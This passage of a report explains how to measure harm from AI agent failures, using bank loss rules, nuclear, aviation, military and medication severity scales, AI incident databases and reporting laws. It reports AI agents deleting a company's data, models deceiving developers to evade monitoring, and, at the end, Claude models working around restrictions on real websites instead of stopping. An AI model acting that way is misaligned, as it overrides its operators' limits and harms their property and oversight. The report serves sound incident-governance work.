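Earlier cases show how much these rules leave out. Under the EU rule, a bank whose trades the exchanges cancelled on the evening of 6 May 2010 would have no loss in its data, while a bank whose trades stood would record its full loss. The deletion at PocketOS would add almost nothing to the loss data, because little was left to write off and banks do not record a founder's lost Saturday as a loss. An earlier EU rule, which remains in the handbook of the UK's FCA as *Article 22 Scope of operational risk loss*, lists overtime, unbudgeted staff costs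 and forgone revenue among the items that banks may collect for risk management but do not count as losses. The Committee's 2010 draft included internal expenses directly linked to the event in the gross loss, but the final text mentions only external ones.

A bank's net loss includes what nobody restored and part of the cost of recovery. It leaves out the first term in the formula for total harm, which is the harm people suffered while they waited for recovery.

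### The example log, gross and net

The log produces three totals:

| Outcome | Events | Gross loss | Net loss | Net loss plus restoration costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard blocked the action | 400 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Staff fully undid it | 40 | $2,000,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Staff undid half of it | 9 | $900,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Nobody undid it | 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
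| Total | 450 | $3,400,000 | $950,000 | $1,030,000 |

The $3.4 million is what the agents' actions would have cost if every attempt at recovery had failed. It is useful for questions about the actions themselves, such as how much damage an agent does when nothing stops it, which averages $68,000 for each of the 50 actions that took effect. Actual losses were lower, so a headline that gives $3.4 million as the year's losses would be wrong.

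The $950,000 is the value that nobody restored, and it is the starting figure when clients claim compensation. Adding the cost of the repairs gives the residual harm, $1.03 million, or about $1.03 per task. A company should use this second figure to work out what these failures add to the cost of its service.

A bank's figures would differ slightly because Basel includes restoration costs in the gross loss if the bank paid outsiders for the work. If all the harmful actions were payments to wrong accounts, the gross loss would be $3.48 million and the net loss $1.03 million. If they were all deletions of the company's own files, the rule on damaged assets would make the gross loss $1.03 million as well. The log doesn't separate payments from deletions, so the true gross loss could be anywhere between $1.03 million and $3.48 million. The log also doesn't give times, so nobody could apply the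 EU's five-day limit.

The threshold matters even more than the choice of total, because it removes whole events:

| Rule applied to the log | Events counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss with restoration costs, no threshold | 50 | $1,030,000 |
| The same, with a threshold of €20,000 | 10 | $950,000 |
| The same, with a threshold of €100,000 | 1 | $500,000 |
| Threshold of €20,000, if one flaw caused all 40 fully reversed actions | 11 | $1,030,000 |

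With the lower threshold, the total falls by only 8%, but four-fifths of the events drop out, because each fully reversed action has a net loss of $2,000, far below the threshold. This hardly matters for setting capital, but it badly distorts a base rate, which for the same year could be 50, 10 or 1 harmful actions per million tasks, depending on the counting rule. Under the 2011 guidelines, banks compared the threshold with the gross loss, so all 50 events would have met a €20,000 threshold. When the Committee applied the threshold to the net loss instead, it removed most reversed harms from the calculation.

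The last row comes from the rule on grouping. Banks must combine losses with a common cause into one event, so 40 repairs at $2,000 each count as a single $80,000 event, which is above the threshold. In an example from the 2011 guidelines, a natural disaster damages three branches of a bank with a threshold of €10,000, and each branch loses €8,000. If each branch treats its loss separately, none reports it, and the data omit €24,000 in losses. Errors by copies of one AI agent are also hard to group, because 40 similar mistakes may have one cause or 40. The log should therefore keep the individual entries however the company groups them.

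### The case for each figure

The case for net losses is that capital exists to cover money that is gone, so a bank doesn't need to hold more capital for a loss it has recovered. A single large error can also dominate a gross total, and the size of such an error often depends only on how many extra zeros someone typed. For the bank that loses €18 million in an average year, one returned transfer of €999 million would equal 55 years of ordinary losses, and a total that included it would obscure the bank's other losses.

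One argument for using gross losses is that recoveries arrive late and depend on other people. A bank that is €999 million short for a week could fail before it gets the money back. Similarly, the 2011 guidelines suggest that when a bank waits a long time to recover a significant loss, the gross amount may be the better input "even when those losses are fully recovered", and that supervisors should rigorously challenge a bank that uses the net figure.

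Like the combined outage figure, a net loss can stay the same while the failures get worse. In the log, staff recovered $2.45 million of $3.4 million, or 72%, which left a net loss of $950,000. If the gross loss doubled to $6.8 million next year and staff recovered 86% of it, the net loss would still be about $950,000. If the recovery rate then fell back to 72%, the same failures would cost $1.9 million.

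The net figure is the right one for capital and budgets, provided that it includes restoration costs and subtracts only money already received, but it is a poor guide to how the system behaves. An operator who records every gross loss and every recovery separately, with dates and however small, can later calculate all the figures in this section, which is impossible from the net loss alone.

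## Rating severity by what happened or by what could have happened

A blocked payment has a gross loss of zero whether it was for $50 or $50 million, so loss records don't distinguish trivial near misses from alarming ones. Safety engineers and hospitals distinguish them by assigning each event a severity level or score. Some ratings reflect what happened (actual severity), some reflect what could have happened (potential severity), and some mix the two. The same event can rate at the top of a scale or near the middle, depending on which kind of severity is used.

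### Nuclear events: how many safeguards were left

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels, plus a Level 0 for events with no safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. The designers aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below it. One death from radiation is Level 4, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident is Level 7. The International Atomic Energy Agency published the rules in *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (IAEA, 2009).

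Most nuclear events harm nobody. If raters looked only at consequences, the manual argues, all of these events would be Level 0 and the scale couldn't put them into perspective. Raters therefore also consider how far an event weakened "defence in depth", the series of safeguards between a fault and an accident. They first work out the level of the worst accident this kind of activity could cause if every safeguard failed. Then they count the independent safeguards that were still working. For shut-down reactors, research reactors and similar facilities, those two facts give a basic rating:

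| Safeguards left | Worst accident is Level 5–7 | Worst accident is Level 3–4 | Worst accident is Level 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Raters can add one level for a deeper weakness, such as a single cause that disabled several safeguards. But they never rate an event without actual consequences above Level 3, because it only made an accident more likely. In one of the manual's examples, a fire in a turbine building cut off all of a reactor's electrical power. Water kept circulating through the core by natural convection, diesel fire pumps supplied water to the steam generators, and nobody was hurt. The event is Level 3 because no safety systems were available and one more failure could have caused an accident.

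In the bottom row of the table, events with one remaining safeguard get the same rating as events with none. By the manual's estimate, a safeguard fails only about once in every hundred times it is needed, so an event with one safeguard left was roughly a hundred times less likely to become an accident than an event that only luck stopped.

The ceiling does not apply to events with actual consequences, including serious damage inside the plant. The manual rates an accident in which more than 10% of a reactor's fuel melted at Level 5, although the radiation that reached people outside would by itself have rated Level 0.

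### Airline events: what accident was credible

Airlines have a method without such a ceiling, called event risk classification (ERC). An aviation industry working group, ARMS, developed it, and the UN's civil aviation agency describes it in ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024). The rater answers two questions. If the event had escalated into an accident, what would have been the most credible outcome? And how effective were the remaining safeguards between the event and that accident? The answers give a score:

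| Most credible accident | Safeguards effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lost, or three or more deaths | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| One or two deaths, or several serious injuries | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outcome for the passengers has no effect on the score. Two airliners that miss each other only by luck score 2,500, the same as if they had collided. Airlines can also add up the scores to see whether total risk is rising, and one event at 2,500 adds more to the total than a hundred events at 21.

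ICAO warns that the method was not designed for use outside aviation, and that an organisation must draw up a model of its own safeguards before using it. The working group no longer meets, and the method has not been reviewed since 2010. But the method is still in use, and has a section in ICAO's *SRM Methods Overview and analysis based on systems thinking* (2026).

### Military hazards: reversible and irreversible damage

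The US military standard MIL-STD-882E, published as *System Safety* (Department of Defense, 2012), is mainly for rating hazards, often before anything has gone wrong. The severity category depends on what the hazard could cause:

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
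| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury costing at least one workday | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury costing no workday | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

These are the 2012 categories. The edition now in force is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

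Only the environmental column mentions reversibility. A significant impact drops by one category if it is reversible. But a loss of $10 million is Catastrophic even if the money is likely to be recovered.

A company could apply the environmental rule to data, rating the permanent loss of a production database as Catastrophic and a restorable loss as Critical. It should use the Critical rating only if someone has already tested the backup.

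Safeguards that make an accident less likely lower the hazard's probability but leave its severity category unchanged. The standard rates probability and severity on separate scales, then combines them in a matrix.

### Medication errors: what happened to the patient

US hospitals use an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, or NCC MERP. The council's web page, NCC MERP's *Types of Medication Errors*, says the index classifies an error by the severity of its outcome. NCC MERP (2022) sets out nine categories:

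| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C | The error reached the patient and did no harm |
| D | The patient needed extra monitoring but suffered no harm |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or a longer one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed help to stay alive, such as resuscitation |
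| I | The error may have contributed to the patient's death |

This index comes closest to the distinctions in the first section of this report. Category B is a near miss, E and F cover harm that ended, and G covers harm that remained. However, the categories are not ordered strictly by lasting harm. A patient whose heart stops but who goes home well a few days later belongs in H, which ranks above the G for a patient who permanently loses some hearing. H ranks higher because the patient came close to dying, so even this index partly reflects potential severity.

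### One overdose on four scales

Suppose an automated pump gives a hospital patient a strong painkiller at ten times the intended rate. The pump's software should have blocked any rate above a set limit, but it didn't. The nurse who checked the rate at the start missed the error. Two hours later another nurse, on a routine round, finds the patient hard to wake and breathing slowly. She stops the pump and gives an antidote. The patient is well the next day and goes home on the planned date.

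Only the medication index fits this case as it stands. The other three need adapting:

- INES covers only radiation, and the 2009 manual excludes harm to patients from their own medical procedures. The adaptation treats the drug as if it were a radiation dose to a member of the public.
- ERC covers flights. The adaptation treats the patient's death as an accident with one or two deaths.
- MIL-STD-882E covers military systems and hazards. The adaptation rates the hazard that the event revealed, which is a pump that can give a tenfold dose.

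The table also rates three variations on the event, to show what each method responds to.

| Method | First nurse spots the error before the drug flows | Overdose, but the patient is unaffected | Overdose, and the patient is ill for a day | The patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCC MERP | B | D | **E** | I |
| INES, adapted | 1 | 2 | **3** | 4 |
| ERC, adapted | 21 | 100 | **100** | 500 |
| MIL-STD-882E, adapted | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | **Catastrophic** | Catastrophic |

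On the medication index, the event is in category E because the patient needed treatment but not a longer hospital stay. One extra night in hospital would put it in category F. A rater who thought the antidote had kept the patient alive could choose category H.

The INES rating is the higher of two ratings, one for what could have happened and one for what did. The worst possible outcome was one death, which is Level 4, but one safeguard was left, the routine round, which lowers the first rating to Level 2. The patient also fell ill, and a non-fatal injury from a high radiation dose is Level 3, so the event is rated Level 3. Someone who thinks a day of drowsiness is much milder than a radiation burn could reasonably leave it at Level 2.

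Under ERC, the credible accident is one death. The remaining safeguard was a round every two hours, and the next round could easily have come too late, so the safeguard counts as "minimal" and the score is 100.

The military category is the same in all four columns because the hazard is the same. If a rater applied the categories to the outcome instead, the patient's day of illness would be Marginal or Negligible, depending on whether the patient missed a day of work.

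In the two middle columns, the pump and both nurses did the same things, and only the patient's tolerance for the drug differed. ERC gives both events 100, which is right for judging how safe the pump is. The medication index rates the first event D and the second E, which is right for judging how much patients suffered. INES ratings depend on both safety and harm, so a reader who sees only "Level 3" can't tell which of them led to the rating.

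### One combined score or two separate ones

A combined score is easy to use. Under INES, raters take the highest level from any criterion, and that one number goes to the press and the public. The score can also trigger action automatically. For example, the IAEA strongly encourages countries to report events of Level 2 and above internationally, within 24 hours if possible. If actual and potential severity had separate scores, a busy manager might read only the actual one and conclude that nothing serious happened in the fire that cut off a reactor's power.

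The drawback is that very different events can share a rating. In one of the manual's examples, a worker at a plutonium facility received more radiation than the annual limit allowed. In another, inspectors found a very small leak in a pipe, with no consequences for anyone. Both are rated Level 2, so a count of Level 2 events would be a poor measure of how many people had been exposed to radiation.

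France faced this choice when its nuclear safety authority drafted a version of INES for patients. IRSN, the country's radiation protection institute, objected to part of the draft in *Déploiement de l'échelle « INES patients » en France* (2018). The existing French scale for radiotherapy left out defence in depth, to avoid confusing medical severity with a failure of the equipment or the department. Under the draft, some events at Level 0 or 1 on the existing scale would have moved to Level 2 or 3. IRSN feared that this would worry patients whom the events had not harmed, and that staff might become less willing to report errors. It wanted criteria based on potential harm kept out of the public rating for radiotherapy, which goes further than asking for separate scores for actual and potential harm.

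In the example log, adding potential losses to actual ones would also obscure changes in the actual harm. If the company assigns each of the 400 blocked actions a potential loss of $500,000, the largest actual loss in the log, they add up to $200 million, nearly 200 times the year's residual harm of $1.03 million. If it instead uses $68,000, the average gross loss of the actions that took effect, they add up to $27.2 million. Either way, residual harm would make up less than 4% of the combined total, so doubling it would barely change that total. Switching from the lower assumed loss to the higher one would multiply the total by about seven.

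Recording two scores avoids this. The company can still have a single list for deciding what to investigate first if it uses the same categories for both scores and sorts events by the higher one. On the medication index, the pump event would be "actual E, potential I, one safeguard left". Totals of harm would use only the actual score. Scoring each event twice takes a little more work, but nobody can recover the two scores later if the company records only a combined one.

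### Common rating errors

The potential score is only as good as the scenario behind it, and raters often choose the worst outcome they can imagine. The manuals differ on how far to go. ICAO notes that ERC's "most credible" outcome is subtly different from the worst outcome. ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2021) describes a related scheme from European aviation authorities as using the worst likely accident. INES raters go furthest and consider any physically possible accident, but they then lower the rating for every safeguard that remained and never rate above the ceiling. A rater who used the INES worst case without those two limits would rate almost everything as severe.

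If the pump's fault is in software that 200 pumps share, it could kill many patients rather than one. Under the IAEA's rule for shipments of several radioactive sources, the rater uses the total amount of radioactive material if the weakness could affect every package, as a fire could, and the amount in a single package if it could affect only that one, as a wrong label could. By the same reasoning, one mistyped rate puts one patient at risk, while a flaw in a shared update puts everyone on those pumps at risk. The rater should write down which further failures the scenario needs, so that others can check whether it is credible.

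Raters also give credit for safeguards that would not have worked. A rater might have counted Railway's 48-hour undo period, for example, although it would not have helped PocketOS. Under the INES rules, two alarms that act through the same switch count as one safeguard, and monitoring counts only if somebody can act on what it detects. A procedure that depends on people gets more credit when they have plenty of time to carry it out.

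The opposite mistake is to overlook safeguards that were working. In the French draft's radiotherapy examples, raters counted at most one remaining safeguard, the one that had caught the error. IRSN pointed to a case where measuring the dose on the patient's body might have been a second safeguard. It also noted that hospitals don't always know every interlock and software alert in the machines they use. A company that runs another firm's AI agent will probably have the same problem, so it should ask the supplier what safeguards the agent has before rating the event.

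A third error is to lower a rating because things turned out well. In an INES example, police evacuated everyone within two kilometres of a damaged reactor, so nobody received a significant dose. The accident is still Level 4, because at that level the rating depends on how much radioactive material escaped. If it depended on the doses people received, a successful evacuation could make a serious accident look minor.

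New information can justify lowering a rating, though. In another example, thieves took an industrial device containing a dangerous radioactive source, and the theft was provisionally rated Level 2. Searchers found the device in a ditch 24 hours later with its shielding intact, and the final rating was Level 1. The discovery showed that a safeguard had held throughout. The pump patient's quick recovery isn't evidence that a safeguard worked, so it should affect the actual score but not the potential score. If engineers later found that the pump had a second, working limit that would have stopped it after three hours, that would justify a lower potential score.

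### Whether raters agree

Raters can disagree about all these judgements. ICAO considers ERC less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix, because the event has already happened and nobody has to guess how likely it was. But judging the remaining safeguards is still partly subjective, and the scores magnify small differences. For the pump, one rater might call the nurse's round "limited", which gives a score of 21, while another might say that only luck saved the patient, which gives 500. Two raters who differ by one step on both questions can reach scores of 100 and 2,500, a 25-fold difference.

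*Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) reports a test of how consistently people apply the medication index, which is mainly about outcomes. To recruit participants, the U.S. Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, wrote to all 550 contacts of a medication error database. Participants sorted 27 written scenarios into the nine categories, using the index alone, a paper flowchart or a computer program, as randomly assigned. The researchers combined some categories for the analysis, partly because people could read them as substantially similar. If categories for known outcomes overlap, people will probably find it even harder to agree on outcomes that never happened.

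A company can measure agreement among its own raters. Suppose two people separately review the 50 harmful actions in the example log that took effect, and each marks those that could credibly have cost over $1 million. Each marks ten, but only four are the same:

| | Second rater: over $1 million | Second rater: less |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: over $1 million | 4 | 6 |
| First rater: less | 6 | 34 |

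They agree on 38 of the 50 actions, or 76%, but most actions are plainly minor, so two people who each picked ten at random would agree on 68% on average (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

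With a result that low, the raters should compare the scenarios they imagined and rewrite the instructions before anyone relies on the potential scores. If the company had asked only one rater, six of the ten actions on its list of severe cases would have depended on which rater it asked.

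## How AI incident databases and reporting laws treat harms that did not last

A company can score each event for both what happened and what could have happened, but people who run public databases or write reporting laws must first decide which events to include. Their definitions differ on near misses and mostly ignore recovery, so a harm undone within an hour usually counts the same as one that lasted. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, whose use of the word "irreversible" may exclude even a very large disruption once it has ended.

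### Harm, near harm and issues in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database records any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a part. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a harm can still qualify after it has been reversed or has passed, as with a corrected filing, an unjustified account suspension or a short-lived injury to someone's reputation. Editors leave out "ordinary friction", such as a chatbot that goes offline for an hour without serious consequences.

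"Near harm" is narrower than this report's term "near miss", because something outside the AI system must have prevented the harm. It covers a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because that safeguard is part of the system. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't qualify either.

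This rule would remove most of the near misses in the example log. If the safeguard that blocked the 400 harmful actions was part of the agent's own system, none of those actions would normally count, however bad they were. The 50 actions that took effect could all count if someone wrote about them publicly, including the 40 that staff fully undid.

Fifty similar events might still not appear as 50 incidents, because editors can file later events as "variants" of the first when the same system causes similar harm for similar reasons. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed this because investigating every repetition separately would overwhelm the editors. An analyst who compares two years of the database therefore has to check whether the counts include variants.

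The same paper introduced a second class, "issues", for alleged harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has detected. The database had received at least nine reports about Israeli security forces' use of facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, but editors had held them back until someone could point to a Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. The AI Incident Database also cites research in which slight changes to street signs fooled machine learning systems. Nobody had yet exploited that weakness, so it was an issue rather than an incident.

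The core fields of an incident record do not include recovery. Editors can later attach a refund or a restored backup as a "response" and add a dated note about it, but these notes are optional. That is why the PocketOS entry can mention the recovered data while the title of the Replit entry still refers to loss. Anyone who wants to determine residual harm from the database has to read the attached reports one by one.

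### Incidents and hazards at the OECD

The OECD classes near misses as hazards rather than incidents. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, and an incident as one that leads to actual harm. If AI were involved, two airliners missing each other by luck would be a hazard, but so would a flaw that has never come close to hurting anyone. Near misses therefore have to be separated from other OECD hazards before they can be counted.

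Neither class requires a minimum severity or duration. The $50,000 database that an engineer restored in five hours would probably be an incident, because the deletion harmed property and left the firm's staff idle. Chloe's cancelled trade would probably be one too, if an AI system triggered the sale and a night without her shares counts as harm to her property.

### How Georgetown changed its scale

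Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre whose coders classified the Flash Crash, first used a scale that mixed actual and potential severity. Harm was "moderate" if people were injured "or nearly injured". It was "severe" if a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so a near miss could get the same rating as a death.

A separate field recorded whether harm had occurred. The counts in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* cover 100 incidents:

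| Was harm caused, or was it a near miss? | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Harm caused | 41 |
| Near miss | 15 |
| Unclear or unknown | 44 |

Near misses could make up between 15% and 59% of the total, depending on how many of the 44 unclear cases were near misses. The severity ratings were not very consistent. Coders marked eight incidents as fatal but rated only six as severe, and at most one other can have been rated "critical", the top category. At least one fatal incident must therefore have been rated below severe or not rated at all.

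Ease of repair mattered only at the lowest level of the scale, where "negligible" harm meant a minor inconvenience or expense that was "easily remedied". The definition doesn't settle how to rate a large loss that is easy to remedy, such as a bank's mistaken transfer of €999 million that is returned within a week.

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, describe the replacement. For tangible harms, meaning injury, financial loss and physical damage, it separates three situations. Suppose a self-driving car fails to see a red light and drives through it:

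- If it hits and injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event.
- If the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, it is a near miss.
- If the junction is empty, it is an issue, because the same failure could hurt someone another day.

The new version also dropped the severity rating, which Hoffmann and Frase left for future work. That fixed the mixing, but the scale no longer measures how severe a harm was. It also does not distinguish events from issues for intangible harms such as discrimination or civil rights violations, because press reports rarely contain enough detail to tell them apart.

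The framework counts short harms in full. It defines financial loss as the inability to "keep, have, or get" something monetary and sets no minimum duration, so someone whose bank account an AI system wrongly froze for a day has suffered a harm event. Damage to infrastructure includes reduced capability, which covers an outage of any length.

The CSET framework classifies near misses as a kind of issue, while the AI Incident Database counts near harms as incidents and uses "issue" for whatever remains. Adding up "issues" from both sources would therefore include near misses from one and omit them from the other. The two also differ in which events they include. CSET's coders reviewed 82 incidents in the information and communication sector, and only 59 met its definition of AI harm, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*.

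### MIT's scores from 1 to 5

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* brought severity back as a numerical score. It rates each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten types of harm, building on CSET's categories. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*. A language model assigns the scores after reading the original reports. MIT reports that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and advises users to treat trends in the data as indicative.

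MIT FutureTech gave a detailed version of the scale to experts whom it asked to forecast harm from AI. Reversibility appears in only one of the ten columns, environmental damage, where "minor, reversible damage" is Level 1 and irreversible damage to habitats is Level 4. Duration plays a part for infrastructure, since a "brief, localized disruption" is Level 1. Direct financial losses depend on size alone:

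| Level | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | $100 billion or more |

The bands leave a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. More importantly, they don't specify whether losses are measured before or after recovery. Each of the 40 fully reversed actions in the example log would be Level 2 if measured by its $50,000 gross loss, but Level 1 if measured by its $2,000 repair cost. The whole year would be Level 3 before recoveries ($3.4 million) and Level 2 after them ($950,000).

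The Flash Crash could be rated at any of the top three levels, depending on which loss is counted. The shortfall of $46 million to $84 million on ETF sales that were not cancelled is Level 3. Schapiro's illustrative figure of $200 million for stop-loss orders is Level 4. The $862 billion fall in market value is Level 5, though the word "direct" should rule that figure out.

Scores based on early reports can also be too high if data comes back later. Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion, written while the data was still missing, supports a higher score than Railway's later post does. Anyone using the tracker to study lasting harm should check the highest scores against later sources, because missing a recovery in those cases would distort the results most.

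### "Serious and irreversible" in the EU's AI Act

For a database, a broad definition costs some editing time. In a law it creates duties and penalties, so legislators have drawn their definitions more tightly. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main ones. Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

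- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not include near misses. It considers reversibility only for critical infrastructure, where a disruption must be "serious and irreversible" to count. The OECD's definition uses almost the same wording for this category but omits that phrase. If an AI system blacked out a city and engineers restored the power by evening, the blackout would be an incident under the OECD's definition. Under the Act, it might qualify only through its side effects, for instance if a patient at home lost the use of a ventilator.

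The restriction exists because electricity, water and telephone networks fail somewhere every day, and a duty to report every interruption would overwhelm the authorities with routine faults. But "irreversible" is a poor filter, partly because it is ambiguous. Almost no disruption qualifies if the word describes the service, since almost every service comes back. If it describes the consequences, almost every long disruption qualifies, because people cannot recover the hours they lost. If an AI system had caused the CrowdStrike failure, it would qualify only under the second reading.

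The other difficulty is timing. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other reportable incidents. More than 30 hours after the PocketOS deletion, the hosting company still couldn't tell its customer whether the data was recoverable. A company in that position must guess within the next few hours whether the loss is permanent, and it has an obvious interest in guessing that it isn't.

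EU law already contains a better filter in the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms. Its thresholds include a duration of more than 24 hours, more than 100,000 affected clients and a financial impact above €100,000, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026). A firm can measure how long a failure has lasted much more easily than it can predict a recovery.

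Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, reporting of serious incidents with high-risk systems was to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for these systems, so a company should check which date applies to it.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting route under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories undertake to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code sets a lower standard for causation than for harm, as a developer can report when the link to its model is only reasonably likely or, in the case of a death, merely suspected. The code addresses irreversibility in its definition of losing control of a model, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". A model that escaped its developer's control for an hour but was then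 easy to shut down would not meet this definition.

### California's four triggers

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to the developers of the most advanced models. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Sidhu and colleagues quote the four triggers:

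| What happened | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accessed, changed or stole a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialised | Harm resulting from it |
| The developer lost control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

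Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Only the deception trigger requires no harm. The catastrophic risk trigger can be met by property damage alone, but a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition.

SB 53 doesn't mention reversibility, which has an odd result for stolen model weights. The theft is nearly irreversible from the start because the developer can never be sure it has recovered every copy, yet the developer must report it only once someone is hurt. Under this trigger, a stolen model that has hurt no one counts the same as a restored database, even though the theft hasn't been undone.

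### A stress test of the reporting rules

Gomez and colleagues looked at what such definitions would miss. They drew up a flowchart for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, compared it with the AI Act, SB 53 and the code of practice, and worked through ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. They also altered details of the incidents to see when the outcome changed. The flowchart has eight criteria:

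1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the system in scope? (The flowchart excludes no field, not even the military.)
3. Did a model give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal the weights of a dangerous model, or has the developer lost control?
4. Is the incident part of a pattern?
5. Has harm of a recognised type reached Level 4 or 5 on MIT's scale?
6. Does the way the harm is spreading call for action across borders?
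7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?
8. Did a near miss or hazard reveal a weakness that others may share?

The outcome is a full international response, an alert or no action. A near miss leads only to an alert, unless it meets the third criterion, which triggers a full response before anyone has confirmed harm.

That third criterion addresses the study's main finding, which is that when a rule requires confirmed harm, the people best placed to give warning often can't do so. A developer can detect that someone has copied its model's weights without being able to see what the thief does with them months later in another country. By the time an injury meets the rule's requirement, it may be too late to contain anything.

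The second weakness is that the rules mostly assess incidents one at a time. Gomez and colleagues would combine events with a common cause, including near misses, if they happened close together. The window is about 30 days when the cause is technical, such as a shared model, and 90 days when different models independently show the same behaviour. The third weakness is that some thresholds come from legal texts and are hard to check quickly, such as whether an event breached obligations that protect fundamental rights.

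A wider reporting duty on developers would not catch every incident. In one case, the Pravda network, a Russian state-sponsored operation, published about 3.6 million articles a year, and a 2025 audit found that major chatbots were repeating its stories as fact. Journalists, intelligence agencies and media auditors found the campaign, which produced no signal in any developer's own systems.

### Four layers of recovery

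The same study replaces the question "is it irreversible?" with four questions, which people can usually answer at different times. The table shows the study's assessment of the Pravda network alongside the PocketOS deletion.

| What has to recover | Pravda network | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Containment: can someone stop the process that causes the harm? | Partly, as blocked sites reappear elsewhere | Yes, the deletion was over in nine seconds |
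| Control: can the responsible party direct or shut down the system? | Not fully, as nobody controls all the affected models | Presumably yes |
| Technical state: can someone restore the data or the model? | Only if developers across the industry retrain their models | Unknown for over 30 hours, then yes |
| Society: can trust, markets and institutions recover? | No clear way | Little at stake |

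For each layer, an assessor estimates D, the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 (reversible) to 1 (irreversible). The assessor starts with the worst value that fits the evidence and lowers it as facts arrive. The reasoning comes from Arrow and Fisher, two economists who showed in 1974 that keeping options open has a value of its own when an action may do permanent damage and more information is coming. An assessor who rates an incident as minor too early can lose the chance to contain it.

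Gomez and colleagues also give a formula for the total impact, I = C × N × D + R, where C is the cost per affected party, N is the number of parties and R is the cost of restoring normal operation. For the 40 reversed actions in the example log, C is $50,000 and R is $80,000. On the first day, D is at its worst value of 1 and the impact is $2.08 million. After full recovery, D is 0 and the impact is $80,000. The formula reproduces the difference between gross and net loss, but like a bank's net loss, it leaves out what people suffered while they waited.

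The method sensibly uses the worst case for triage and the final value for statistics, but two of its other features need work. The first is that it sets D to 1 for everything that follows if the responsible party can't regain control of the system. This is appropriate for a model running uncontrolled on the internet but less so for a deletion, because a hosting company can restore a customer's data from a copy the agent can't reach, even if no one regains control of the agent.

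The sixth criterion is also too broad as written, since confirmed harm in two countries is enough for a full response, however small the harm. An AI billing system would meet it by overcharging one customer in France and one in Spain by €10, even if it refunded both.

### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes how its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

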